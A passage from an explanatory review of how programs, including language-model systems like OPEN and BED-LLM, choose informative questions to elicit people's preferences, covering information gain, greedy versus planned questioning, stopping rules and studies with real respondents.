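The gradient-based method's questions were about as good as those from other methods. In simulated sessions with films, Vendrov and colleagues measured regret, the difference in utility between the respondent's best film and the one the program would recommend. The best gradient-based version and exhaustive search each needed six pairwise questions to cut regret to about a tenth of its starting value. A simple shortcut needed only five. It draws two hypotheses about the respondent at random and asks her to choose between the best film under one and the best film under the other. With the books, the gradient-based method did well only when it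 started from questions generated by this shortcut.

In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues avoid calculating a posterior. They assume that a recommender system has records of past sessions, each with the questions, the answers and some measure of how satisfied the person was with the final recommendation. They train a neural network on these records to predict how a person with a given history of answers will respond to the next question, and how much utility she will get if the system makes its recommendation now. To value a question, the system predicts the utility after each possible answer, takes the average weighted by the predicted probability of each answer, and subtracts the utility it predicts without the question.

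Martin and colleagues tested this on film and music data with simulated respondents, who answered questions such as "Do you like science fiction?" Compared with a conventional Bayesian program that searched in the same way, the trained network was usually faster and led to recommendations with higher utility. The network doesn't require utility to be a weighted sum or tastes to follow a normal distribution, but it does require data from many earlier sessions. Martin and colleagues generated these sessions by asking simulated people random questions, and they point out that a real system's records would cover fewer of the possible questions.

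### Questions that only pay together

The second objection is to greedy selection, which means choosing the best next question without planning the ones after it. Suppose a host wants to know whether his two guests agree about spicy food, because he will cook one dish if they agree and two if they don't. Each guest likes spicy food with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The host can ask two questions.

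If he asks the first guest, the second guest is still equally likely to agree or disagree with her whether she says yes or no, so he gains 0 bits from her answer about whether they agree. He also gains 0 bits from the second guest's answer alone. From both answers together he learns whether they agree, a gain of 1 bit.

A mutual friend offers a hint about whether the two guests agree, and her hints are right 70% of the time. Her hint gains 0.119 bits, so a greedy host asks her first. Afterwards, each guest's answer still gains nothing by itself, so he has no reason to ask either of them. Asking a second, equally reliable friend would bring his total to only 0.219 bits. A host who plans two questions ahead would ask both guests and know for certain whether they agree.

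The value of information has the same weakness if the host calculates it one question at a time, since neither guest's answer alone would change what he cooks. The unreliable noise question from earlier was also worth nothing by itself, because one answer couldn't change the recommendation. But suppose the adviser asks about noise in two different ways, and the client's mistakes on the two questions are independent. If she says both times that noise bothers her, the probability that she is sensitive rises to 0.58, and he should switch to the quiet flat. The two questions together are worth 0.27.

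Vendrov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their film simulations. One method considered only questions about the five films with the highest expected utility. Its first question had the highest expected value of any method's and reduced regret the most, but the method then fell behind and took nine questions to reach the level that others reached in five or six. Exhaustive search also reduced regret the most over the first two questions and then lost its lead. Vendrov and colleagues attribute this to choosing questions one at a time.

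### When greedy selection is good enough

Greedy selection works well when questions have diminishing returns, so that asking one never makes another more informative on average. This holds if the user's answers to different questions are independent once we know the target.

The answer-side formula shows why. On average, knowing an earlier answer cannot raise the predictive entropy of a later one, and may lower it by helping us guess that later answer. If the answers are independent given the target, the formula's second term stays the same, so the gain from the later question cannot increase on average.

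Diminishing returns guarantee that a greedy list of questions gains at least 63% of the information that the best list of the same length would. Suppose the best five questions would gain 10 bits together. At least one of them must gain 2 bits or more when asked first, so the adviser's greedy first choice also gains at least 2 bits, leaving a gap of at most 8. By the same argument, each later question closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap. After five questions the gap is at most $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the original 10 bits, so he has gained at least 67% of what the best list would. For longer lists the guarantee falls towards $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Greedy selection often does better than this worst case.

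The spicy-food example lacks diminishing returns because the answers are not independent given the target. If the host already knew that the guests agreed, he could infer the second guest's answer from the first's. If he instead wanted to learn each guest's taste, each answer would give him 1 bit, and greedy selection would include both questions. So choosing questions for their information about the decision, which helps with the first objection, can strengthen the second, because an adviser with a narrow target has more reason to look ahead.

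The 63% guarantee also applies only to lists fixed in advance. When the adviser adapts to the client's answers, a particular answer can make a later question more informative, even though the question's average informativeness across all possible answers can't rise, so a guarantee needs stronger conditions. If there are many equally likely types of client and every answer is a reliable yes or no, the adviser can always ask the question that splits the remaining types most evenly. The average number of questions is then at most the best plan's average multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of types. This guarantee can fail if answers are unreliable.

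Zhao and colleagues use greedy selection but cite a warning from active search, a related problem in which a program tries to find as many items of a given kind as possible. There, greedy selection can be arbitrarily worse than looking just two steps ahead, and the best long-range plan is hard even to approximate.

### Planning several questions ahead

Craig Boutilier proposed in 2002 that elicitation should be treated as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which the decision-maker never sees the true state and has to act on evidence about it. Here the hidden state is what the client wants. At each turn the adviser can either ask another question, which takes time and effort and changes the adviser's beliefs, or stop and recommend a flat.

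Let $V_n(P)$ be the utility he can expect if he has beliefs $P$ and can ask up to $n$ more questions, and let $c(q)$ be the cost of question $q$. Then

$$V_n(P) = \max\left\{\text{EU}^*(P),\ \max_q \left[\sum_y p(y \mid q)\, V_{n-1}(P_y) - c(q)\right]\right\}$$

with $V_0(P) = \text{EU}^*(P)$. The first option in the braces is to recommend now. The second is to ask the best question and carry on in the best way after each answer. With one question left and no costs, the formula picks the question with the highest expected value of information. With two left, it picks a pair of questions that only pay together, such as the host's questions to his guests.

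Planning several questions ahead is difficult because there are so many possible interviews. With the 990 candidate pairs that Handa and colleagues used, and two possible answers to each, there are about 30 quadrillion sequences of five questions and answers. According to Martin and colleagues, early work on planned elicitation mostly computed a complete plan before the session. Newer programs instead search during the session, starting from the answers already given.

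*Preference Construction* does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, the program repeats four steps:

1. Starting from its current beliefs, it follows a sequence of questions that has done well in earlier repetitions, with a bonus for questions it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a new question to the end of that sequence.
3. It fills the rest of the interview with random questions, predicts the answers, and calculates how far the whole interview would reduce its uncertainty.
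4. It credits the result to every question in the sequence.

When time runs out, the program asks the opening question whose simulated interviews had the best average result. In the spicy-food example, suppose half of the simulated interviews that begin with the first guest continue with the second guest and gain 1 bit, while the other half continue with the friend and gain 0.119 bits. The average is 0.56 bits. Interviews that begin with the friend gain 0.119 bits whoever is asked next. The program therefore asks a guest first, although her answer alone gains nothing.

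The program measures uncertainty by the variance of its posterior rather than by entropy. In simulations with 6 to 10 options and 2 to 5 features, *Preference Construction* compares the program's tree search with six other ways of choosing questions, including random choice, two greedy rules and two versions of those rules that look further ahead. On average, tree search left the least uncertainty about the respondent's weights, the winner of each pair and each option's rank. In most settings its lead grew as the interview went from two questions to eight, as we would expect if planning were the reason. But these were small problems, since even ten options form only 45 pairs.

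Tree search did less well in the larger tests by Martin and colleagues, who compared it with a search that examines every question down to a fixed depth. The full search led to better recommendations. On the two larger data sets, with 100 possible questions each, it was too slow to look more than one question ahead, which made it the same as ordinary greedy selection, but it still beat tree search. Tree search could run faster because it didn't examine every question. The simulated respondents also had a 10% chance of leaving at each turn, which makes long plans less attractive. If a plan helps only after five answers, there is only a 59% chance that a respondent gives all five.

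Together, the tests don't show that planning ahead is generally worth the extra computation. It is most likely to help when the list of questions is short or when the designer can see that some questions belong together. In the second case, the designer can instead combine the pair into a single question with four possible answers, which takes little extra computation. The program would then ask both guests, even with greedy selection.

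### What a question costs

So far we have mostly treated questions as equally hard to answer. Zhao and colleagues instead divide each question's expected information gain by the time it takes to answer, and ask the question with the highest ratio. To estimate these times, they timed 408 online workers who ranked New York hotels by guest rating, price and distance from Times Square and the airport. Ranking a whole set took about 5.3 seconds per hotel. Picking the best few out of ten took about 32 seconds plus 1.4 seconds for each hotel picked, probably because workers spent most of the time reading the descriptions.

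We can combine these times with the most that each kind of answer could tell us, which is the logarithm of the number of possible answers:

| Question | Average time | Maximum information | Maximum per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between 2 hotels | 10.7 seconds | 1 bit | 0.09 bits |
| Pick the best of 10 | 33.6 seconds | 3.3 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Rank all 10 | 53.3 seconds | 21.8 bits | 0.41 bits |

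Real answers carry less information than this because people make mistakes and the program can partly predict what they will say. Still, the figures suggest why a full ranking can be worth asking for even though it takes five times as long as a single choice. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, one standard criterion almost always selected full rankings, and the criteria rarely selected questions that asked for just the best of ten.

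These simulations used a group-decision version of the method, in which a program questions 20 people to predict what a separate group of five will choose. Choosing questions by how much they improved the least certain comparison per dollar cost 20% to 23.5% less than asking random questions to reach the same accuracy. Because the baseline was random questions, we can't tell how much of the saving came from taking cost into account and how much from choosing informative questions.

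A ratio is useful because bits and seconds have no common unit. With the value of information, the adviser can express the burden of answering in utility as well and subtract it. If answering the noise question is as bad for the client as losing 0.1 points on her flat, the question has a net value of 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that the amount subtracted could also depend on the order of the questions, since a second question about the same outcome takes less effort than a question about a new one, and that it could be larger for questions that are hard to answer.

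### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. Another is to stop when the adviser's entropy falls below some level, but this can keep him asking about things that don't affect his recommendation. In the first flat example, he knows which flat to recommend as soon as the client has answered the noise question, although he still has 1 bit of uncertainty about gardens.

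Chajewska and colleagues stop when the expected loss from recommending now falls below a threshold. The loss is the difference between the utility of the option that is really best for the respondent and the utility of the one the program would recommend. Since the program doesn't know her true utilities, it averages the loss over its posterior:

$$\text{Expected loss} = \sum_\theta p(\theta) \left[\max_x u_\theta(x) - u_\theta(x^*)\right]$$

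Here $u_\theta(x)$ is the utility of option $x$ under hypothesis $\theta$, and $x^*$ is the current recommendation. Before the noise question, the adviser would recommend the noisy flat. This is right for 80% of clients, but the other 20% would lose 6 points compared with the quiet flat, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A reliable answer reduces the expected loss to zero. With many hypotheses, the program draws a sample from the posterior, finds the best option for each draw and averages the losses.

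They tested the rule on utilities that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study, when they were considering prenatal tests. These tests can detect conditions such as Down's syndrome but carry a risk of miscarriage. The decision model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. In each run, the program learned its prior from four-fifths of the women and then simulated questioning the rest, using their recorded utilities as the answers.

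With the looser of two thresholds, it stopped after an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. No interview took more than 16 questions.

Some recommendations were worse than the averages suggest. The largest loss for any woman was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. The stopping rule limits the expected loss, which the program calculates from probabilities that can be wrong for a particular person. The program usually overestimated the loss, so it stopped later than it otherwise would have. The answers came from stored utilities, so the test doesn't show how the program would perform if a woman contradicted herself.

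Martin and colleagues mention another rule, which is to stop when the expected value of information of the best remaining question is small enough. If the adviser measures the burden of asking in utility, that burden is a natural cut-off. But a program that looks only one question ahead can stop too early under this rule. In the example with unreliable answers about noise, the question had a value of zero, so the adviser would stop immediately. Yet his expected loss was 0.2 × 5 = 1, because a noise-sensitive client would get a flat worth 0 to her instead of one worth 5.

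The expected loss is also the most that further questions could be worth, since even perfect knowledge of the client could only eliminate that loss. If it is smaller than the burden of asking even the easiest question, the adviser should stop. If it is high but no single question seems worth asking, he should consider what two questions would be worth together or look for a more reliable question.

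## How does the method work with real respondents?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated respondents, whose answers come from a formula. Real people refuse to answer, get tired and misread questions. Fewer studies have tested adaptively chosen questions on real people, and some of the most detailed evidence comes from economists who study how people feel about gambles.

### Ten questions about gambles

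In *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (2018), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues used expected information gain to choose questions for a representative sample of 2,000 American adults in an online survey. Each person answered ten questions about gambles and ten about whether to take a smaller sum sooner or a larger sum later. About six months later, 1,465 of them took the survey again. The survey paid people according to their choices in two parts picked at random, and they earned $9 on average.

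In one kind of question, the respondent could take a coin toss with a gain on one side and a loss on the other, or get nothing. Her answer depends largely on her loss aversion, which is how many times as much a lost dollar counts for her as a gained one. As an invented example, suppose the toss wins $10 or loses $8 and, for simplicity, each extra dollar is worth the same. If her loss aversion is 2, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 × 8 = −3 to her, and she should refuse. If it is 0.5, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 3, and she should accept.

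The answer model is the Bradley–Terry model with an added parameter for how consistently each person chooses, which the program also estimated. Chapman and colleagues didn't allow repeated questions, because the program would eventually have repeated one to measure this consistency better.

Allowing for mistakes matters because a method that halves the range after each answer can't recover from one. Suppose a respondent's true loss aversion is near the top of the range and she clicks the wrong button on the first question. A halving method discards the upper half, and its estimate stays below the midpoint however many questions follow. A program that allows for mistakes lowers the probability of the upper half without ruling it out, so later answers can raise it again.

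### How many questions does it save?

Chapman and colleagues tested the program on the recorded answers of 120 students who had each answered the same 140 questions in earlier experiments. The program picked a question, looked up the student's answer, updated its probabilities and picked the next one. After 20 questions, its estimates differed by an average of 12% from those based on all 140 answers. With 20 questions in random order, the difference was 21% to 22%. Matching the program's 20-question accuracy with random questions took about 45 questions for loss aversion and about 55 for risk aversion, so the program needed roughly 60% fewer questions.

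The students' answers were real, but the program didn't choose the questions they saw. A live respondent who sees one finely balanced gamble after another may tire faster or answer less carefully than someone who sees a mixture. The replay also treats the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth. And a random order is a weak baseline, since a researcher who had to fix 20 questions in advance would try to pick good ones.

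Economists more often use a price list, which shows a gamble beside a column of rising sure amounts. The row at which someone switches from the gamble to the sure amount indicates what the gamble is worth to her. Another common method is a menu of six gambles from which she picks one. Chapman and colleagues simulated 10,000 people to compare the methods:

| Method | Average error, loss aversion | Average error, risk aversion |
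|---|---|---|
| 10 chosen questions | 21% | 21% |
| 20 chosen questions | 15% | 15% |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% |
| Menu of gambles | Not measured | 35% |

The simulated people made mistakes in exactly the way the program assumed, which favours the program. But the simulation may also have overstated how well price lists work. Real people give contradictory answers to them, such as valuing one gamble in a way that rules out their answer about another. In a separate survey, 37% of respondents did this, compared with 20% in a simulation of the same lists. Many real respondents switched at an eye-catching row, such as the first or last, which the simulation didn't allow for.

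Nobody knows real respondents' true values, so the survey can only offer indirect evidence of accuracy. Estimates from the chosen questions changed less over six months than those from price lists. People of all levels of cognitive ability finished the chosen questions equally fast, while the price lists took everyone longer, especially people with lower scores. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, a 2024 revision of the work, also reports that the method was more stable and faster than the alternatives.

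Stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a habit of answering can be as stable as a preference. Someone who always takes the gamble because it is more fun will look the same in both surveys. The correlation between risk aversion and cognitive ability is a better clue. It was −0.21 with chosen questions but only −0.04 with price lists. Random error weakens correlations, so the price lists could have been noisier. If so, the two methods should agree better among people who answer consistently, and they did.

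The survey compared questions chosen by the method with price lists rather than with the same kind of question in random order. Its results therefore reflect both a simpler format and a better choice of questions, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

Chapman and colleagues' main finding also shows the danger of a confident prior. Earlier studies, mostly of students, suggested that a large majority of people are loss averse. In this sample, 53% gave losses less weight than gains, and the median loss aversion was 0.98. The method probably didn't cause the difference, since it gave a median of 1.99 among 439 people in laboratory studies. Chapman and colleagues had started from a uniform prior, which treats every value in a chosen range as equally likely. In the replay, this prior chose questions almost as well as one built from the students' own results. A prior based on students would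 have barely improved the choice of questions, and it would have wrongly treated half the population as probably loss averse.

### Choosing between products

Market researchers were already adapting their questions to each respondent. Their standard tool is conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products described by several features and a statistical model estimates how much they value each feature. In 2007 Olivier Toubia, John Hauser and Rosanna Garcia published an adaptive version that allows for mistaken answers. Like the quick method of Canal and colleagues, it picks options that the respondent is about equally likely to choose and that differ where the estimate is least certain. They tested it with more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and considered the results promising compared with existing methods. This supports choosing questions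 in this way, but it doesn't directly test expected information gain.

Toubia, Evgeniou, Johnson and colleagues (2013) later developed a similar design for risk and time preferences in *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*. Their method also uses what is known about how preferences vary between people. According to Chapman and colleagues, the respondents were online workers whose average loss aversion was close to that in laboratory studies.

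### Why an informative question can be hard to answer

An adviser who looks for an even split tends to find close options, and a small calculation shows how little he learns from them. In this constructed example, he has two equally likely hypotheses about a respondent's preferences and can show her one of two pairs of flats. In the clear pair, flat A is better by 2 points under one hypothesis and worse by 2 points under the other. In the near-tie, the difference is only 0.5 points in each direction.

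He can't predict her answer in either case, so both pairs have a predictive entropy of 1 bit. But under the Bradley–Terry model, with a gap of 2 points, she picks the flat she prefers 88% of the time. Even if he knew which hypothesis was true, 0.527 bits of uncertainty about her answer would remain, so the expected information gain is 1 − 0.527 = 0.473 bits. With a gap of 0.5 points, she picks the flat she prefers only 62% of the time, so 0.956 bits would remain and the expected gain is 0.044 bits. He would need at least eleven answers to near-ties to learn as much as he expects to learn from one answer to the clear pair.

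The near-tie scores badly because the formula's second term subtracts the client's own indecision.

The volume-removal rule described earlier has no such term. For a pair of options its score is

$$1 - p_A^2 - p_B^2$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the adviser gives to each answer before he asks. The score depends only on his predictions, so it can't distinguish a client who is torn from a client he doesn't know well. Here are both pairs again, with a pair of identical flats and a fourth pair in which flat A is better by 3 points or worse by 2:

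| Pair | Utility of A minus B | Expected information gain (bits) | Volume-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | +2 or −2 | 0.473 | 0.500 |
| Near-tie | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.044 | 0.500 |
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Slightly unbalanced | +3 or −2 | 0.595 | 0.497 |

The fourth pair is the most informative, but it gets the lowest volume-removal score because the adviser expects her to pick flat A 54% of the time rather than exactly half. An adviser who chooses questions by volume removal would show her the same flat twice before showing her the fourth pair.

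Volume removal became popular in robotics after Dorsa Sadigh, Anca Dragan and colleagues used it in 2017 to learn what people want a robot to do. They also proved that choosing one question at a time comes reasonably close to the best possible sequence, as measured by the volume removed. That guarantee is of limited use because the robot may learn nothing from the question that removes the most volume.

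### Robots that ask easier questions

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues tested volume removal and information gain on real people. Fifteen participants judged the movements of a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws an object into baskets, and twelve judged those of a real robot with an arm. For each task, a participant watched 30 pairs of movements and chose the better one in each pair. Each rule had selected half of the pairs, which appeared in random order so that participants couldn't tell which rule had selected a pair.

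After each choice, participants rated how easy it had been. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

To check what the program had learned in the simulated tasks, the researchers then showed each participant two movements, one planned from what the program had learned with each rule. Participants significantly preferred the one based on information gain. This test is useful because people judged the result themselves, so it didn't depend on measuring the distance to an assumed truth. The researchers left the real robot out of this test because planning its movements would have taken too much computation.

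The study had too few participants to measure the difference between the two rules precisely, though it can show a large one. It also didn't include random questions. In the simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. Much of the improvement in easiness may therefore come from not using volume removal, which tends to pick hard questions. Before the session, participants ranked the features of the movements by importance to help them answer consistently. People without that preparation may fit the answer model less well.

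In the simulations, information gain reduced wrong answers most at the start of the interview. We would expect this, because even well-chosen questions tend to get harder. Early on, the hypotheses differ widely, and the adviser can find pairs for which they predict very different answers. Later, the remaining hypotheses are similar. Suppose he knows that each extra ten minutes of commuting lowers a flat's value to the client by 1 point, and that a quiet street adds either 2.8 or 3.2 points. To find out which, he has to ask her to compare a noisy flat with a quiet one about 30 minutes further away. The quiet flat is then only 0.2 points better or worse, and her answer gives him 0.007 bits of information.

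Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty can reflect how long a question takes, how many similar ones the person has already seen, or how hard it is to understand. In one test, they gave a question a smaller penalty if its two options differed mainly in a single feature.

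They prove that this is the right time to stop if the aim is to maximize the information gained minus the cost of asking. Because questions have diminishing returns, a question that isn't worth its cost now won't, on average, become worth it after others. The proof compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a plan that continues only after a surprising answer.

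### When the respondent can't decide or isn't paying attention

The model with an "about equal" answer includes a threshold for the smallest difference the respondent can notice, which Bıyık and colleagues set to 1 point in their simulations. At that setting, a respondent says "about equal" 46% of the time when two options are identical and 22% of the time when one is better by 2 points. In the second case, her chance of picking the worse option is 5%, compared with 12% when "about equal" isn't offered.

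The extra answer raises the information gain of the clear pair from the last example from 0.473 to 0.521 bits. It also fixes the worst fault of volume removal, which was giving identical options the highest score. In the simulations, learning was still faster with information gain. But the study with real participants didn't offer the third answer, so it provides no evidence of how people use that answer. Someone might say "about equal" because the flats really are equally good, because she doesn't understand the difference, or because she wants to finish the interview. The model treats all three as evidence that the utilities are close.

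In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the gap in utility grows, but an inattentive respondent makes mistakes however large the gap is. We can allow for this by assuming that she answers some fraction of questions at random. If that fraction is 10%, the gain from the clear pair drops from 0.473 to 0.372 bits.

Chapman and colleagues' consistency number offers some protection, because the program can estimate that a respondent is erratic and give her answers less weight. The researchers also repeated their analysis without the people who seemed to be rushing, and the overall results hardly changed. This suggests that rushing had little effect on the survey's averages, though the estimate for any one person who rushed could still be wrong.

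When money is at stake and the next offer depends on the last answer, a respondent can gain by misrepresenting her preferences early to get better offers later. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive designs generally have this weakness but consider it a minor concern in practice. To exploit it, a respondent would have to work out how the program chooses its questions. A client negotiating with an estate agent might not find that so difficult, since she has an obvious reason to understate what she would pay.

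### When the respondent doesn't answer at all

The plain formula assumes that every question gets an answer. If the adviser learns nothing from a refusal, he should multiply a question's expected information gain by the probability that the client answers it. Suppose he could ask her to pick her favourite of seven flats, which would gain 1.2 bits, or her favourite of three, which would gain 0.7. If clients answer the longer question 40% of the time and the shorter one 90% of the time, their values are 0.48 and 0.63 bits, so he should ask the shorter one. (These figures are also invented.)

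*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* applies this correction to surveys that estimate what share of a population would choose each product. Each question lists some of the products and asks for a favourite. The program starts with a guessed response rate for each length of list and revises it as people answer or refuse. If the starting guess counts as one answer and one refusal, and people then answer 6 of 8 questions with lists of that length, the estimated rate is (1 + 6) / (2 + 8) = 70%.

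The test used simulated respondents, seven products and 100 questions. There are 120 possible lists of two or more products. After the last question, the squared errors in the estimated shares were as follows:

| How the program chose questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.01304 |
| Expected information gain | 0.01519 |
| Gain times response probability, checking every list | 0.01192 |
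| Gain times response probability, checking about two-thirds of the lists | 0.01171 |

Plain information gain did worse than random choice, probably because it kept selecting questions that would have been very informative if people had answered them. With the correction, the error was about 9% to 10% lower than with random questions and more than 20% lower than with plain information gain.

These differences are modest, and the reported errors come without a margin of uncertainty. The partial search even did slightly better than the full search it was meant to approximate, so at least some of the variation is probably chance. Still, the result shows that a program can lose the whole benefit of choosing its questions if it ignores refusals. The size of that risk with real people depends on how often they refuse, which we can't learn from a simulation.

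Multiplying by the response probability also assumes that a refusal reveals nothing about the respondent's preferences. A client's refusal to discuss her budget may be a sign that it is small, or that it is large and she wants to hide it. A fuller answer model would treat "no answer" as one of the possible answers, with a different probability for each type of client. The 2026 method also estimates response rates only from the length of the list. A respondent who willingly compares seven flats at the start may skip the same question after half an hour, so a designer would also need to let the rate depend on how many questions came before.

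### What happens if the answer model is wrong?

The program uses its answer model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. If the model underestimates how often people make mistakes, for example, the program will ask them to make finer distinctions than they can and then draw too strong a conclusion from their replies.

A researcher can correct the second error after the interview by analysing the recorded answers again with a different prior or model. Chapman and colleagues did this with several forms of the utility function and always found much less loss aversion than earlier studies of students had. They also tested a model in which people judge gains and losses relative to the stake they received at the start, and it predicted only 48% of choices correctly, compared with 88% for the original model. So a researcher can use the answers to detect some badly wrong assumptions,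 as long as she thinks of an alternative to compare.

A researcher reanalyzing the survey can't go back and ask different questions. All the gambles were coin tosses, which kept them simple and avoided the problem that people often misjudge small probabilities. As a result, no later analysis of the answers can show how the same people would treat a 1% chance of a large loss, the kind of risk people buy insurance against.

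## How are language models made to choose questions this way?

Most of the methods described so far need a list of features and possible questions before the interview starts. An adviser who has listed only quiet, gardens and commuting may never find out that his client needs a ground floor for her piano. A language model doesn't need such a list, because it can ask about anything and interpret answers in the client's own words. But language models are bad at keeping track of how uncertain they are, and a question's expected information gain depends on that uncertainty. Researchers have therefore tried having the language model supply ideas and wording while an explicit probability calculation chooses the question.

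### What happens when a language model simply asks

The simplest approach is to prompt a language model to ask good questions. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues tried this in 2023. Handa and colleagues, who built on their work, say that prompted models can find the features that matter in areas as different as news recommendation, software engineering and moral reasoning, but often ask uninformative questions. When GPT-4 questioned people this way about their taste in news, one participant complained that it seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said that it kept asking the same question.

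In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on 21 language models. They took test questions with known right answers from ten existing collections, covering mathematics, science, logic and social reasoning, and paired each question with simulated respondents who wanted the answer explained in different ways. One respondent might want plain words and reassurance, while another might want precise technical terms.

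Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the respondent, with the chance to ask her up to five questions first, and with her full list of preferences. A language model graded how well each answer suited her. The researchers then scored the condition with questions on a scale where 0 is as good as having no information and 100 is as good as having the full list.

Of the 210 combinations of model and test collection, 61 (29%) scored below zero, meaning the model served its respondents worse after questioning them than it would have with a generic reply. Each score summarizes many simulated conversations, so the share of single conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower than 29%. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* nevertheless quotes the figure as the share of elicitation attempts that backfired, and Li and colleagues word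 it similarly in their abstract. Scores ranged from −50 to 40, so even the best combination achieved less than half the improvement that full knowledge of the respondent made possible.

The models struggled partly because they asked too few questions, averaging about one and a half when they could ask five. Scores were generally higher when they asked more. But when the researchers forced the models to ask two, four or eight questions, results improved only on the social and common-sense tasks. On mathematics and science tasks, the models' answers suited the respondents less well as the number of questions rose.

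The models solved 65.2% of the problems when they knew nothing about the respondent, 61.8% when they had her full profile and 60.1% when they had to question her. About two-thirds of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred even when the models asked no questions. A better rule for choosing questions can fix only part of the loss, because a model can ask good questions and still use the answers badly. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

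### Letting the language model name the features

Handa and colleagues built an early program that divides the work, called OPEN, and tested it in 2024 on people's taste in news articles. It runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the task and lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance.
2. The program sets a prior for the respondent's weight on each feature. The prior is centred on zero and spreads more widely for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
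3. The program calculates the expected information gain of every pairwise question in which each option has two of the ten features, and picks the best.
4. GPT-4 turns the winning pair into an ordinary question and makes up an example article for each option.
5. The respondent chooses an option, and the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
6. To predict which of two real articles she would rather read, GPT-4 works out which features each article has and the program applies her weights.

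Because the prior is centred on zero, the program starts by treating her as equally likely to like or dislike science stories. The ranking only affects its estimate of how strong her preference is.

In an invented example, the calculation picks a pair in which option A has the features "science" and "politics" and option B has "celebrities" and "food". The respondent might then be asked, "Would you rather read about how governments set climate targets, or about a film star's new restaurant?" GPT-4 writes the question, but it doesn't choose which features to compare or determine how far the respondent's answer should move the weights.

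Participants recruited online answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles, seeing only the headline and opening of each. Each version of the method had its own group of 39 to 48 people. The researchers scored a version by how much its predictions improved on those it made before the first answer, added up over the session, so earlier improvement led to a higher score.

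Three comparisons show what each part contributed. The Bayesian model predicted choices better from answers to pairwise questions chosen by information gain than from answers to pairwise questions chosen by GPT-4. GPT-4 had the same ten features to work with, so this comparison, made with real people, nearly isolates the effect of question choice. Next, the researchers gave GPT-4 the answers to the questions chosen by information gain, and it predicted choices less well than the Bayesian model did with the same kind of interview. Finally, they removed the wording step and showed people the bare features of each option. Predictions became much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

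However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including those chosen by information gain. This is unsurprising, since a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, while a free answer might name four interests in a sentence. OPEN did best overall only because its Bayesian model used the pairwise answers much more effectively than GPT-4 did, and that model can't read free answers. Choosing the most informative question is less useful when the program can choose from only one narrow kind.

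The scoring may also have favoured OPEN's predictions over GPT-4's. A language model can guess before the interview which articles most people prefer, while a prior centred on zero gives both articles in a pair the same chance of being preferred. If GPT-4 started from a higher accuracy, it had less room to improve. This doesn't affect the comparison between two sets of questions when the same model makes the predictions.

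The groups were also small. If a version predicts about 60% of choices correctly, chance alone makes the average for 40 people vary by about 2 points. Two versions would have to differ by nearly 6 points for us to be reasonably confident that one was better, and by more if some people are harder to predict than others.

Participants found OPEN's questions no more demanding than the others. But their opinions of an interview did not reliably reflect how well it had worked. People who answered GPT-4's own pairwise questions at first felt that the questions had covered their preferences well, but lowered their ratings after seeing the real articles.

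### Hypotheses written in words

OPEN settles on ten features at the start and can't add an eleventh. Choudhury and colleagues remove this limit in their program BED-LLM, where a hypothesis about the respondent is a piece of text. In Twenty Questions it is the name of a person, animal or thing, and in a film interview it is a paragraph describing someone's taste. At each turn in Twenty Questions, the program does the following:

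1. It asks the language model for a varied batch of hypotheses that fit the answers so far, aiming for at least 15.
2. It checks each hypothesis against every earlier question. If the model gives the actual answer a probability below 0.2 under that hypothesis, the program discards the hypothesis. It treats the survivors as equally likely.
3. It asks the model for 15 candidate questions, usually showing it the survivors and telling it to split them evenly.
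4. It calculates the expected information gain of each candidate with the answer-side formula, using the model's own probabilities for each answer.
5. It asks the best question, records the answer, and carries over the hypotheses that still fit.

The check in step 2 is necessary because language models suggest candidates that contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers had established that the mystery person was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's list of candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also repeat the same few candidates. When the researchers drew 200 hypotheses separately in another game, a handful of names, including Vincent van Gogh, kept recurring. Asking for a varied batch and then ignoring the model's own ranking counteracts this.

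The filter is only a rough substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose the adviser has three equally likely descriptions of a client, and she says she would live above a café. (These descriptions and their numbers are invented.)

| Description of the client | Chance of a "yes" | Probability by Bayes' rule | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs silence to work at home | 0.05 | 3% | 0% |
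| Likes a lively street | 0.9 | 58% | 50% |
| Cares mainly about rent | 0.6 | 39% | 50% |

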